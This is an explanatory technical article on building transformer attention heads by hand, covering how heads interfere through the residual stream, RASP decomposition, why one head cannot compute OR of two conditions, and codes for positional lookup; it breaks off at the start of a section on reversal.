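# Constructing transformer attention heads that carry out specified computations without interference

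## What an attention head computes and how heads interfere

A transformer is a neural network that keeps a vector of numbers for each position in a sequence and updates those vectors layer by layer. Most large language models are transformers. Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head scores all positions, then copies in a weighted average of information from them. Heads normally get their weights from training, and researchers work out afterwards what each one does, usually only in part. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, mentions a report that individual heads appear to track aspects of sentence structure and meaning.

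Instead of training a head's weights, a person, a compiler or a language model can write them directly so that the head performs an operation the designer chose in advance. Most useful constructions need several heads, and those heads share one store of numbers. Interference is any change that one head causes in another head's result beyond what the specification requires.

Much of the interest in constructed heads comes from interpretability research, which tries to work out what a network computes from its weights and activity. Interpretability methods are hard to evaluate on ordinary trained models because nobody knows for certain what those models compute. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler from short readable programs to transformer weights, so that researchers could try their methods on models they already understood completely. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers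 in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) tests AI agents in a similar way, using 84 circuits derived from Tracr programs. A circuit is the part of a network responsible for one behaviour. Compiled weights look unlike trained ones, so the benchmark uses retrained versions, which keep the known circuit but have more ordinary weights. The retraining often fails. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), an attempt on 30 candidate programs left only 8 usable models, mostly because the retrained network no longer reproduced its program's behaviour on new inputs.

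Theorists also construct heads to prove that transformers can compute a given function, since it is enough to exhibit weights that compute it. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Giannou, Rajput and colleagues) shows that a transformer with hand-set weights and a constant number of layers, run in a loop, can emulate a small computer, including its program counter and conditional branches. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) collects the constructions that such proofs rely on.

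The newest use is exact computation inside an existing language model. Sah (2026), in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, compiled addition, subtraction and multiplication into two pretrained models without training examples. Rivadeneira Quintero (2026), in *Don't Train It, Write It*, had an AI agent write 20-digit multiplication into Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model that fails at the task even when it reasons step by step. One resulting module adds 100 attention heads and 6,252 feed-forward neurons to the model. Although the agent could run the model only on numbers of up to 6 digits, the modules scored 100% on numbers of 13 to 20 digits.

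### Tokens, positions and the residual stream

A transformer's input is a string of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. The first step turns each token into a vector. Neither attention nor the feed-forward layers have any built-in representation of order, so the model also needs a code for position, and in the basic design of Yang and colleagues the two simply add up:

$$x_i = \mathrm{we}(t_i) + \mathrm{pe}(i)$$

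Here $t_i$ is the token at position $i$, $\mathrm{we}$ is the word embedding and $\mathrm{pe}$ is the position embedding. Designers of constructed models often use one-hot vectors for the tokens, in which each possible token has its own dimension that is 1 when the token is present and 0 otherwise.

The vector $x_i$ is the starting content of the residual stream, the vector at each position that every layer reads and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original embedding and everything the earlier layers have written. Its width ranges from hundreds of dimensions in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Whatever a layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative.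 *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding circuits, likewise treats the whole model as a collection of components that read from the stream and write to it.

Each transformer layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, in that order. Attention carries information from one position to another. The feed-forward part then works on each position separately and computes

$$\mathrm{ff}(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

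where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Logic and arithmetic on values that already sit at the same position are jobs for this part. After the last layer an unembedding matrix converts each position's vector into the model's output, which in a language model is a set of scores for the next token.

To store a variable in the stream, a designer reserves a subspace for it, meaning a set of directions. In constructed models this is usually a block of coordinates, such as dimensions 8 to 11, chosen for convenience. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. They leave normalisation aside, as most of the theory does at first.

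### One head in full

A head has four matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$. The first three linearly map the residual stream to a query, a key and a value.

$$q_i = W_Q x_i \qquad k_j = W_K x_j \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

The query encodes what position $i$ looks for, the key what position $j$ offers to be found by, and the value what $j$ passes on. The attention score for a pair of positions is the product of query and key, scaled down by the square root of their length $d_k$. The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1:

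$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}$$

The head averages the values with these weights and sends the average through the output matrix:

$$h_i = W_O \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

The model adds $h_i$ to the residual stream at position $i$. In models that generate text from left to right, a mask sets the score of every position after $i$ to minus infinity, which gives those positions zero weight.

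Suppose position 3 can attend to positions 1, 2 and 3, with scores of 2, 0 and 0. Since $e^2$ is about 7.39 and $e^0$ is 1, the attention weights are roughly 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. If the values at those positions are 5, 1 and 3, the head outputs about 4.36. This is closer to 4 than to the 5 the head was meant to copy from position 1, even though position 1 gets the largest weight.

Yang and colleagues omit $W_O$ from their definition because, in their setup, it adds nothing to what a transformer can compute. Writing it explicitly is still useful when the goal is to keep heads from interfering, because $W_O$ determines which directions of the residual stream a head can change.

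### The two products that define a head

The four matrices never act alone. Substituting the queries and keys into the score gives

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^{\top} (W_Q^{\top} W_K)\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

and substituting the values into the output gives

$$h_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, (W_O W_V)\, x_j$$

A head depends on its weights only through two products. The query-key product $W_Q^{\top} W_K$ determines where the head reads. The value-output product $W_O W_V$ determines what it copies and into which dimensions it writes the copy. Two heads with the same two products compute the same function, even if their individual matrices differ. For example, rotating all the queries and keys together leaves every attention score unchanged.

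In a set of exercises from the Transformer Circuits Thread, the series in which Elhage and colleagues published their framework, readers write such matrices by hand. In one exercise, the residual stream has 16 dimensions, the head's queries, keys and values each have 4, and the head must copy dimensions 0–3 of the position it attends to into dimensions 8–11 of the current position. A simple solution is to make $W_V$ a 4 × 16 matrix that picks out the first four coordinates and $W_O$ a 16 × 4 matrix that places them in rows 8 to 11. Their product is a 16 × 16 matrix of zeros, apart from four 1s where rows 8–11 meet columns 0–3. Its nonzero columns correspond to the dimensions the head reads, and its nonzero rows to the dimensions it writes to.

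The query-key product, not that matrix, determines which position the content comes from. If the product selects the previous token, the head copies the four dimensions from the left neighbour, and a different product would make it copy the same dimensions from somewhere else. This separation makes construction manageable because a designer can choose what to copy and where to copy it from one at a time.

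What a head copies from a token cannot depend on the current word, and Elhage and colleagues observed the resulting errors in small trained models. A single head can learn to raise the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". Because it attends back to "keep" in both cases and copies the same information, it also raises the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Two heads would avoid these errors if one attended to "keep" only from "in" and the other only from "at", each with its own value-output product.

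### Heads in one layer add up

Textbook descriptions of attention stack the results of all the heads in a layer into one long vector and multiply it by one large output matrix, which makes it look as if the heads mix. They don't. Elhage and colleagues cut the large matrix into one block per head. For two heads with averaged values $r^1$ and $r^2$, this gives

$$\begin{bmatrix} W_O^1 & W_O^2 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} r^1 \\ r^2 \end{bmatrix} = W_O^1 r^1 + W_O^2 r^2$$

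The heads in a layer run independently, and the layer sums their outputs. Each head reads the residual stream as it was before any of them wrote to it, so no head's result can affect another's within the layer. Each head also has its own softmax, so a strong match in one takes no attention weight away from another. The outputs first combine in the sum, and the feed-forward part of the layer is the first component to read it.

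A head that needs another head's result must therefore be in a later layer. The product of the later head's input matrix and the earlier head's output matrix, such as $W_V^2 W_O^1$, shows how much of the earlier head's output the later head reads. If this product is zero, the later head's values contain nothing that the earlier head wrote to the stream at the position being read. The same check applies to $W_Q$ and $W_K$. The earlier head's output can change where the later head attends if it enters through the query or key. If it enters through the value, it changes what the later head carries.

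The Transformer Circuits Thread exercises include a case where one head deliberately uses another's output. Two heads in successive layers both attend to the previous token. Three of the second head's four value dimensions read that token's own content, and the fourth reads a dimension that the first head has filled with content from one token earlier. The fourth dimension therefore carries information from two tokens back, although neither head attends that far. The same effect is interference when the specification does not call for it.

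### Hard attention

Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero to a position the head is allowed to read, because $e^s$ is positive for every finite score. This is awkward in proofs, so theorists often replace it with hard attention, an idealisation that puts all weight on the highest-scoring position or positions. Variants of hard attention differ in how they handle ties. With scores of 1, 4, 4 and 2, leftmost-hard attention puts all its weight on position 2, rightmost-hard attention puts it all on position 3, and average-hard attention gives each of the two positions one half.

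Yang and colleagues report that leftmost-hard attention has been called "hard" and "unique-hard", and average-hard attention "hard" and "saturated", so a theorem about "hard attention" may concern either. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) uses the more explicit terms. When all of a head's scores are equal, softmax and average-hard attention average over the whole sequence, which is a standard way to count things. A head that must choose a single position cannot do this. Yang and colleagues also cite an argument that average-hard attention is a realistic approximation to how trained transformers behave. Softmax comes close to hard attention when the score gap, the difference between the intended position's score and the highest other score, is large. The gap of 2 in the example above was too small.

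### Four routes of interference

The equations leave four ways for one head's work to disturb another's.

1. Two heads write to the same dimensions of the residual stream, and a later component reads the sum instead of either result.
2. A head's query or key matrix picks up a feature that another head wrote for some other purpose, which changes the scores and can send attention to the wrong position.
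3. Softmax leaves some attention weight on positions that the head should ignore (leakage), and whatever other heads have stored there enters the average.
4. Most transformers rescale the whole residual stream vector before a layer reads it, so a large output from one head makes everything else at that position reach the next layer smaller.

How much heads interfere depends largely on how much room the stream has. Elhage and colleagues expect little trouble with a small number of heads, because each works with only 64 or 128 dimensions of a much larger stream, so heads "can very easily write to completely disjoint subspaces and not interact". But the same paper expects the stream as a whole to be crowded. A feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the dimensions by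 100 to 1 and cannot each have a dimension of their own. Trained models seem to manage through superposition, which uses directions that are not quite perpendicular to store more variables than there are dimensions.

A model built from scratch can avoid most of this interference by being wider. Yang and colleagues prove that two transformers can run side by side inside a larger one, each in its own block of dimensions, without changing either output. The zeros between the blocks close the first two routes completely. Leakage can still blur a head's result, but only with content from its own block. Their lemma assumes a transformer without layer normalisation, which is a real restriction because layer normalisation's rescaling factor depends on both blocks.

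Pretrained models are harder because the stream already carries content that the designer did not choose. The obstacles Sah lists include an unknown rescaling that differs from token to token and the lack of any direction that the original model leaves unused. With ordinary settings, attention also leaked onto off-target tokens. Sah widened the stream to make room, adding 1,140 dimensions to one of the two models for the arithmetic. Rivadeneira Quintero combined several modules in one model, each with a gate, a number that multiplies everything the module writes and should be zero outside the module's own task. One development module's gate opened on every newline, which broke another module that tracked shuffled objects.

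## Breaking a task into operations that one head can perform

Before writing any weights, a designer has to work out which steps of the task need a head and which of those depend on another head's result. The usual notation for this is RASP, a small programming language introduced in *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021).

### RASP

Every value in a RASP program is a sequence with one entry per position. The program starts with two of them, `tokens` (the input) and `indices` (the position numbers), and builds others with four operations.

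- An elementwise operation computes each entry from entries at the same position, as in `indices + 1` or `tokens == "x"`.
- `select` compares a sequence of keys with a sequence of queries and produces a selector, which is a yes-or-no table with a row for each query position and a column for each key position.
- `aggregate` takes a selector and a sequence of values and averages, in each row, the values in the columns marked yes.
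- `selector_width` counts the yes entries in each row.

With keys 0, 1, 2, queries 1, 2, 3 and the comparison "key < query", the selector's first row marks the first column, the second row marks the first two and the third marks all three. Aggregating the values 10, 20, 30 averages the marked values in each row, which gives 10, 15, 20.

Elementwise operations correspond to feed-forward layers, selectors to query-key products, and aggregations to value-output products. `selector_width` needs no new mechanism, because one or two heads can compute it, depending on whether the input has a start token.

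A selector must include or exclude each pair of positions based on that pair alone. "Attend to every x" meets this requirement, but "attend to the nearest x" does not, because it also depends on what lies between the two positions. Real heads are less limited, since softmax gives the most weight to the highest score and a designer can make nearer positions score higher. Weiss and colleagues consider adding an operation for this, `select_best`, which would cut their program for checking two kinds of brackets from four layers to three.

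### Counting heads and layers

The program determines the transformer's layout. Each aggregation runs in a head, which must be in a later layer than any head whose result it uses. Elementwise operations go into the earliest layer where their inputs are ready. Two aggregations in the same layer can share a head if they use the same selector.

Take sorting, with positions numbered from 1 and no repeated values:

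```
smaller = selector_width(select(tokens, tokens, <))
target  = smaller + 1
result  = aggregate(select(target, indices, ==), tokens)
```

On the input 7, 2, 5, the first line counts how many tokens are smaller than each one and gives 2, 0, 1, so the target positions are 3, 1, 2. In the last line, each position attends to the token whose target is that position. Position 1 therefore attends to the 2, and the full result is 2, 5, 7. The second head uses the targets, which depend on the first head's count, so with a start token the computation takes two layers with one head each. The feed-forward part of the first layer turns the first head's output into a target position.

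The layer and head counts of a RASP program are upper bounds. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers of the size each program called for, and then smaller ones. For reversing a sequence, the bound looked tight. Average accuracy fell from 99.9% to 23.1% without the second layer, and doubling the heads in the remaining layer raised it only to 41.2%. For sorting, accuracy was 99.8% with two layers and 99.0% with one. The one-layer models seem to have found a different algorithm. With only 100 possible tokens, one head can give every position the frequency of each token, and each position can then compute which token belongs there. Because another algorithm may need fewer layers or heads, it is worth looking for one before settling on an architecture. RASP also doesn't estimate how wide the residual stream has to be.

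### An example with two heads

One small example runs through the rest of the construction. The input is "BOS x a c x", at positions 0 to 4, where BOS is a start token. There is no causal mask, so every position can attend to every other. Two heads work on this input:

- Head M (for "move") returns, at each position $i$ from 1 to 4, the token at position $5 - i$. It reverses the sequence.
- Head C (for "count") returns, at each position $i$ from 1 to 4, the fraction of tokens at positions 1 to $i$ that are x.

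| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | x | a | c | x |
| Head M reads position | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Head M's answer | x | c | a | x |
| Head C reads positions | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 |
| Head C's answer | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Whatever the heads write at position 0 does not matter. As selectors, with rows for positions 1 to 4 and columns for positions 0 to 4, the two heads are

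$$S^M = \begin{bmatrix} 0&0&0&0&1\\ 0&0&0&1&0\\ 0&0&1&0&0\\ 0&1&0&0&0 \end{bmatrix} \qquad S^C = \begin{bmatrix} 0&1&0&0&0\\ 0&1&1&0&0\\ 0&1&1&1&0\\ 0&1&1&1&1 \end{bmatrix}$$

Head M is a version of the reversal program of Weiss and colleagues, and head C is the main example in *Tracr*. The general programs both need two layers. Reversal first has to compute the length of the input, which takes a separate head. *Tracr*'s compiled counting model does not use its first attention layer. It marks which tokens are x in the first feed-forward layer, then averages the marks in the second attention layer. Here, the length is fixed at four tokens after BOS, so $5 - i$ just relabels the positions, and the one-hot token vectors already mark which tokens are x. Both heads can therefore run in parallel in the first layer.

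Head M reads one position at a time, so it can copy a one-hot token vector and output a valid token. If head C copied one-hot vectors at position 3, it would output one third each of x, a and c, which is not a token. Head C has to average a number instead. For this reason, *Tracr* allows one-hot values only in heads that never select more than one position.

### NOT and AND

Many useful selectors combine two conditions, such as "holds the same token and is further left". RASP allows selectors to be combined freely with AND, OR and NOT, but a single attention head does not.

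A selector fits in one head if some query-key product gives all the selected positions the same score and every other position a lower one. The equal scores matter because constructed heads multiply all scores by a large factor, the inverse temperature (100 by default in *Tracr*), before the softmax. This pushes the weight on unselected positions to practically zero, but it would do the same to a selected position that scored 1 less than another selected position.

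NOT only requires negating the query-key product. If the selected positions score 1 and the rest score 0, negation lowers the selected positions to −1 and leaves the others at 0, which is now the highest score.

For AND, the designer adds the two query-key products. Positions that meet both conditions score 2 and all others score at most 1, so after scaling, the others get almost no attention if any position scores 2. An early draft of the *Tracr* paper missed this, and the published version thanks a LessWrong user for the correction. In the LessWrong discussion of *Tracr*, a commenter pointed out that softmax turns scores of 0, 1,000 and 2,000 into only two values. The method needs a start token (BOS) because the positions that score 1 would otherwise share the attention when no position meets both conditions. *Tracr* gives BOS a score of 3/2 so that it receives the attention instead.

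Negating both conditions and combining them with AND gives NOR, which selects the positions that meet neither condition. Those positions score 0, and the rest score −1 or −2.

### Why OR fails

In ordinary logic, NOT and AND are enough to build every other operation, and negating NOR gives OR. But negating the NOR scores gives 0, 1 and 2, which are the AND scores again. This happens because the negation acts on the scores, which are not true-or-false values. AND and NOR come out right only after the softmax has flattened everything below the top score.

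Suppose a head in the running example should attend from position $i$ to every position that holds the same token (condition A) or is position $5 - i$ (condition B). From position 4, which holds x, position 1 meets both conditions and scores 2, while position 4 meets only A and scores 1. OR requires a weight of one half on each, but at an inverse temperature of 100, position 1 gets essentially all the weight. From position 2, which holds a, the same head works correctly because position 2 meets only A, position 3 meets only B, and they tie at 1. The fault appears only when one position meets both conditions, so a few tests could easily miss it.

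Other weights do not help. With tokens and positions stored in separate dimensions, the score that a fixed query gives to a position is a number for its token plus a number for its place. Write $s_{AB}$ for the score of a position that meets both conditions, $s_A$ and $s_B$ for positions that meet only one, and $s_0$ for a position that meets neither. Then

$$s_{AB} + s_0 = s_A + s_B$$

because each side contains the same four numbers. OR requires $s_{AB} = s_A = s_B$, and it follows that $s_0$ has the same value too. The head would attend equally to positions that meet neither condition.

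Lemma F.1 in the *Tracr* paper extends the argument by also comparing different queries. It assumes that the two conditions read separate variables stored in perpendicular subspaces. The query is then a sum $q_A + q_B$, the key is a sum $k_A + k_B$, and the score is $(q_A + q_B)^{\top} W (k_A + k_B)$ for some query-key product $W$. The proof supposes that $W$ implements "A or B".

1. Condition B is not constant, so it accepts some pair $q_B^1, k_B^1$ and rejects some pair $q_B^0, k_B^0$.
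2. Take a query containing $q_B^1$ and two positions whose keys contain $k_B^1$ but differ in their A part, $k_A$ and $k_A'$. B accepts both positions, so their scores must be equal. Subtracting one from the other gives $q_A^{\top} W (k_A - k_A') = -(q_B^1)^{\top} W (k_A - k_A')$. The right-hand side does not contain $q_A$, so the left-hand side is the same for every $q_A$.
3. Now take a query containing $q_B^0$ and two positions whose keys contain $k_B^0$. Their scores differ by $q_A^{\top} W (k_A - k_A') + (q_B^0)^{\top} W (k_A - k_A')$, which by step 2 is again the same for every $q_A$. The ranking of these positions does not depend on what condition A is looking for.
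4. B rejects all of these positions, so the head should select exactly those that A accepts. Since their ranking is fixed, A must accept the same keys for every query, apart from queries for which it accepts none.
5. The same argument with A and B exchanged puts the same restriction on B.

(The printed proof loses a term in step 2 and concludes that the left-hand side is zero. The lemma survives, because the later steps only need it to be the same for every $q_A$.)

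So unless one condition is constant, each must split into separate tests on the query and the key. "Holds the same token" does not split, because a query for "a" matches different keys from a query for "c". *Tracr* leaves open whether OR works for conditions that do split, but it often fails for those too. For example, "holds x" and "is at an odd position" both test only the key, but if x can occur anywhere, the four-score identity rules out their OR.

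A single head can still compute "A or B" in some cases. If conditions A and B can never both hold for the same pair of positions, adding their yes-or-no tables gives only scores of 0 and 1, so OR works. It also works if both conditions compare the same two variables, because the designer can then write one table for the combined condition. For example, "one place to the left or one place to the right" needs only a table of position pairs.

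Sorting with repeated values is a practical example of this problem. Weiss and colleagues break ties by position, so each token counts the tokens that are smaller than it and the equal tokens to its left. All smaller tokens must receive the same score regardless of position, so position cannot affect the score. But then equal tokens on the left and right also receive the same score, so the head cannot select only those on the left. *Tracr* avoids the combined selector by adding a small multiple of the position number to each value before sorting. This makes every value distinct, so a plain "smaller than" comparison is enough.

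### Pairing the variables

The general fix is to make both conditions depend on the same variables. A feed-forward layer before the attention head combines token and position into one variable, with one dimension for each possible token-position pair. A single table of scores can then express any condition on these pairs, including any OR.

Pairing two variables multiplies their dimensions. In the running example, four possible tokens and five positions take 9 dimensions when stored separately and 20 when paired. A vocabulary of 1,000 and a context of 1,000 positions would take a million dimensions instead of 2,000. *Tracr* could pair variables automatically but leaves it to the programmer, partly because of the size and partly because each selector would no longer match exactly one head. Compiling functions of several variables into complete lookup tables causes similar growth in the feed-forward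 layers. *ALTA*, another compiler, reduces this growth by storing only the rules a program uses.

Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023), in *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*, use a related method for programs in which every variable is true or false. They rewrite the selector as a list of cases, each with a part $\alpha_\ell$ that concerns the query position and a part $\beta_\ell$ that concerns the key position, chosen so that no two cases can hold at once. A feed-forward layer computes all the parts, and the next layer's head computes

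$$s_{ij} = \sum_\ell \alpha_\ell(i)\, \beta_\ell(j)$$

At most one term is 1, so the score is 1 for selected positions and 0 for the others. This avoids the double counting that occurred with OR. However, the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

### One complex head or several simple ones

The alternative is to give each head a condition it can handle and let a feed-forward layer combine the results. If the task requires only the number of positions that meet A or B, one head can count the positions that meet A, a second those that meet B, and a third those that meet both. The feed-forward layer adds the first two counts and subtracts the third. From position 4 in the example above, this gives 2 + 1 − 1 = 2, the correct count.

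A LessWrong post, *How many attention heads do you need to do XOR*, works through an even smaller case. The input is two bits followed by an equals sign, and a linear readout at the equals sign must indicate whether the bits differ. One head of any dimensions cannot do this, because its readout, once multiplied by the softmax denominator, obeys the same identity as the scores above. The total for 00 and 11 therefore equals the total for 01 and 10, so the readout cannot be positive for one pair and negative for the other. Two heads are enough if one attends to 0s and the other to 1s, with a score of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If each head outputs the total weight it puts on matching tokens, the two outputs add up to about 1.15 when the bits differ and 0.84 when they agree, so a threshold of 1 separates the cases. One head followed by a feed-forward layer would also work.

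Yang, Chiang and Angluin prove that, in their hard-attention setting, a task can be split until no head needs to compare queries with keys. Suppose the task is to attend to a position that holds the same token as the query position, and the alphabet is x, a, c. One head would attend to x's, another to a's and a third to c's, whatever the query position holds. The feed-forward layer then keeps the result from the head for the query position's own token. In general, this takes one head for every combination of the query-side conditions, so each further condition doubles the number of heads.

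C-RASP, a relative of RASP, moves information between positions only by counting how many earlier positions meet a condition, which a head does with all its queries and keys set to zero. Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025), in *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, prove that such programs match a class of fixed-precision transformers layer for layer, so giving up content-dependent attention requires no extra depth, but it does require more width. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) notes that the usual construction needs about two dimensions for every variable in the program, and the number of variables can grow very large. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, describe a family of lookup tasks with a size parameter $m$. One ordinary softmax head can solve each task with a width proportional to $m$, while any C-RASP program for it must have size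 at least on the order of $2^m/m$, which is about 52,000 for $m = 20$. Altabaa and colleagues found the same gap between the two kinds of attention when they trained models on these tasks.

A lookup therefore takes far fewer resources with one head that compares queries with keys than with several simple heads. But a simple head, with zero queries and keys, gives every position the same score whatever other heads have written, so nothing in the stream can change where it attends. Several simple heads can also share a layer and combine their results in that layer's feed-forward part, whereas pairing variables requires a feed-forward layer before the head, which moves the head one layer later. However, each extra head needs dimensions for its output. Pairing is usually tidier for a combined condition over small variables, but splitting the condition across heads is often the only practical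 choice when the variables are large, provided the number of heads stays small.

Heads M and C need neither repair, because both compare positions with positions. They must be separate heads, though, because a head uses a single set of attention weights for everything it copies to a position. At position 1, head M must put all its weight on position 4, while head C must put all its weight on position 1.

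## Choosing queries and keys so that a head reads the right position

Heads M and C use only position numbers to determine where to read. For example, head M must read position 3 from position 2, whatever tokens the two positions hold. This operation is an index lookup, in which every position $i$ has a target address $p_i$ and the head reads position $p_i$. The address can be a fixed function of $i$, as in head M, or a number that an earlier layer computed.

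The query encodes the target position and each key encodes its own position, so the designer needs a code in which the dot product of query and key is highest when the two positions match. The code also determines the score gap. The gaps below are for the unscaled product $q_i \cdot k_j$. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ shrinks them, but the designer can undo this by scaling up $W_Q$.

### Four codes for an address

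Yang and colleagues describe four codes. The simplest is one-hot. The stream at position $i$ holds the one-hot vector of the target, the one-hot vector of $i$ itself and a value $v_i$, and the three matrices each pick out one of these blocks:

$$W_Q = \begin{bmatrix} I & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix} \qquad W_K = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & I & 0 \end{bmatrix} \qquad W_V = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

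The score is 1 at the target and 0 everywhere else, so the gap is 1 at any length. For $N$ positions this takes $2N+1$ dimensions.

Nearly perpendicular vectors use the same matrices but shorter codes. Each position gets a random vector of $m$ coordinates, all equal to $+1/\sqrt{m}$ or $-1/\sqrt{m}$. The product of two different vectors is then small, though rarely zero. It stays within $\pm\varepsilon$ for every pair, except with probability $N^{-k}$, if

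$$m = \left\lceil \frac{12k}{\varepsilon^2} \ln(2N) \right\rceil$$

Yang and colleagues take $\varepsilon = 1/4$, which guarantees a gap of at least 1/2. The width grows only with the logarithm of $N$, but the constant is large. With $k = 1$, the formula gives 1,460 dimensions for 1,000 positions, more than the 1,000 a one-hot code needs, and 2,786 for a million positions. This width is guaranteed to be enough, but a smaller $m$ may also work, so a designer can try one and check all the pairs.

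The layer-norm hash needs only four numbers per address:

$$\phi(p) = \frac{(p,\; 1,\; -p,\; -1)}{\sqrt{2(p^2+1)}}$$

Layer normalisation produces this hash, up to a constant factor, from the vector $(p, 1, -p, -1)$. The dot product of the hashes of $p$ and $j$ is the cosine of the angle between the directions $(p, 1)$ and $(j, 1)$, so it equals 1 only when $p = j$. At large addresses these directions nearly coincide, so the product for a wrong position can be very close to 1. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li, Svete and colleagues, 2026) gives a guaranteed gap of $1/(4(T^2+1)^2)$ between matching and non-matching products for addresses up to $T$. The actual gap for positions 99 and 100 is about 5 billionths.

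Such a tiny gap is tolerable in proofs with hard attention. The hash is useful there because heads count by averaging, so a head that should compute $p$ often outputs $p/i$ instead. Normalising $(p/i, 1/i, -p/i, -1/i)$ gives the same hash as normalising $(p, 1, -p, -1)$, because the common factor $1/i$ cancels. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) uses this to let a transformer read the tape of a simulated Turing machine. The head returns both the tape symbol and the hash of the position it read. If the requested address is not on the tape, the returned hash differs from the requested one, and a later layer can detect the failed lookup. The method needs a layer norm that acts on these four numbers alone, which standard transformers lack.

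The remaining code stores $j$ and $j^2$ at each position:

$$q_i = \begin{bmatrix} p_i \\ 1 \end{bmatrix} \qquad k_j = \begin{bmatrix} 2j \\ -j^2 \end{bmatrix} \qquad q_i \cdot k_j = 2p_i j - j^2 = p_i^2 - (j - p_i)^2$$

Since $p_i^2$ is the same for every $j$, the score depends only on the squared distance from the target. The nearest neighbours score exactly 1 less than the target, however long the input. If leakage in an earlier head has shifted $p_i$ by $e$, the gap falls to $1 - 2|e|$, so the head still reads the right position as long as $|e| < 1/2$.

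The drawback is the size of the numbers. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic represents every whole number only up to about 16.8 million, which $j^2$ reaches at position 4,096. The weights must also be very exact. Suppose the query-key product has a stray entry $\chi$ that multiplies $p_i$ by $j^2$. The target's lead over its right neighbour is then

$$1 - \chi(2p_i^2 + p_i)$$

With $\chi$ at one millionth, the target still leads by 0.98 when it is at position 100, but the neighbour leads by 1 when the target is at position 1,000.

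Zhu and Chiang (2026), in *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, analysed this sensitivity for a single-layer model. For the lookup to work at every position up to $n$, the stray entry must shrink like $1/n^2$ and any imbalance between the two main coefficients like $1/n$. The share of weight settings that solve the lookup therefore falls like $1/n^3$. When they trained the model on inputs of up to 51 tokens, it averaged 60% accuracy at ten times that length, where guessing gives 50%. A modified model, in which the error from $\chi$ no longer grows with length, reached 85%. A designer can write exact zeros, but rounding the weights or training them further could bring the error back.

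This code also has a use outside proofs. According to @austegard.com, in *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?*, the company Percepta used it in March 2026 for memory addresses in a program interpreter compiled into a transformer. Because the keys lie on a parabola, a geometric search can find the highest-scoring one without checking every position, so lookup time grows only with the logarithm of the context length.

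| Code | Dimensions for target, position and value | Gap with 100 positions | Preferable when |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | $2N+1$ | 1 | The input is short, or the selector is an arbitrary table |
| Nearly perpendicular | $2m+1$, with $m$ growing like $\log N$ | At least 1/2 | The input is long and numbers must stay small |
| Layer-norm hash | 9 | About 0.000000005 | Addresses come from counting, and attention is hard |
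| $j$ and $j^2$ | 5 | 1 | The input is long and the arithmetic is precise enough |

One-hot position codes are the sensible default for a small hand-built model. They need one dimension per position, but they work equally well at any distance and can express any selector that depends only on positions.

### Shifts and rotations

In a positional permutation, every position reads exactly one position and no two positions read the same one. With one-hot codes, the query-key product can simply be the permutation matrix. For example, this matrix makes each of four positions read its left neighbour:

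$$\begin{bmatrix} 0&0&0&1\\ 1&0&0&0\\ 0&1&0&0\\ 0&0&1&0 \end{bmatrix}$$

The first position has no left neighbour, so here it reads the last position instead. With $j$ and $j^2$, the scores $2(i-1)j - j^2$ give the same shift without the wrap-around.

Another compact code puts $m$ positions at equal distances around a circle and stores position $i$ as a cosine and a sine:

$$c(i) = \begin{bmatrix} \cos i\theta \\ \sin i\theta \end{bmatrix} \qquad \theta = \frac{2\pi}{m}$$

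Hampe, Strobl and colleagues (2025), in *Concise One-Layer Transformers Can Perform Dictionary Lookup*, use this code to look up tokens as well as numbers. The product is 1 for a match and at most $1 - 1/m^2$ otherwise. The actual gap is larger than the guaranteed $1/m^2$, but it shrinks with length and is about 0.002 with 100 positions.

Moving one place to the left on the circle is a rotation, and a single matrix does it for every position at once:

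$$c(i-1) = \begin{bmatrix} \cos\theta & \sin\theta \\ -\sin\theta & \cos\theta \end{bmatrix} c(i)$$

The designer puts this rotation into $W_Q$ and leaves the keys as they are. The query from position $i$ then matches the key at $i-1$. *The Art of Transformer Programming* (Leviathan, 2022), a booklet of programs written directly into transformer weights, calls such codes linearly shiftable. The original transformer's position embeddings are also linearly shiftable, because they consist of many sine-cosine pairs that turn at different speeds, and a shift rotates each pair by its own angle.

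Extra pairs widen the gap, but some rotation speeds help much more than others. Leviathan calculated how much weight a position gets when the query equals that position's code and the scores are not sharpened. With 256 positions and 256 dimensions, the original embeddings give the position a weight of only 0.94 in the worst case, because many of the pairs turn so slowly that neighbouring positions have almost the same code. Random speeds give sharper attention with far fewer dimensions.

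### Reversal and head M

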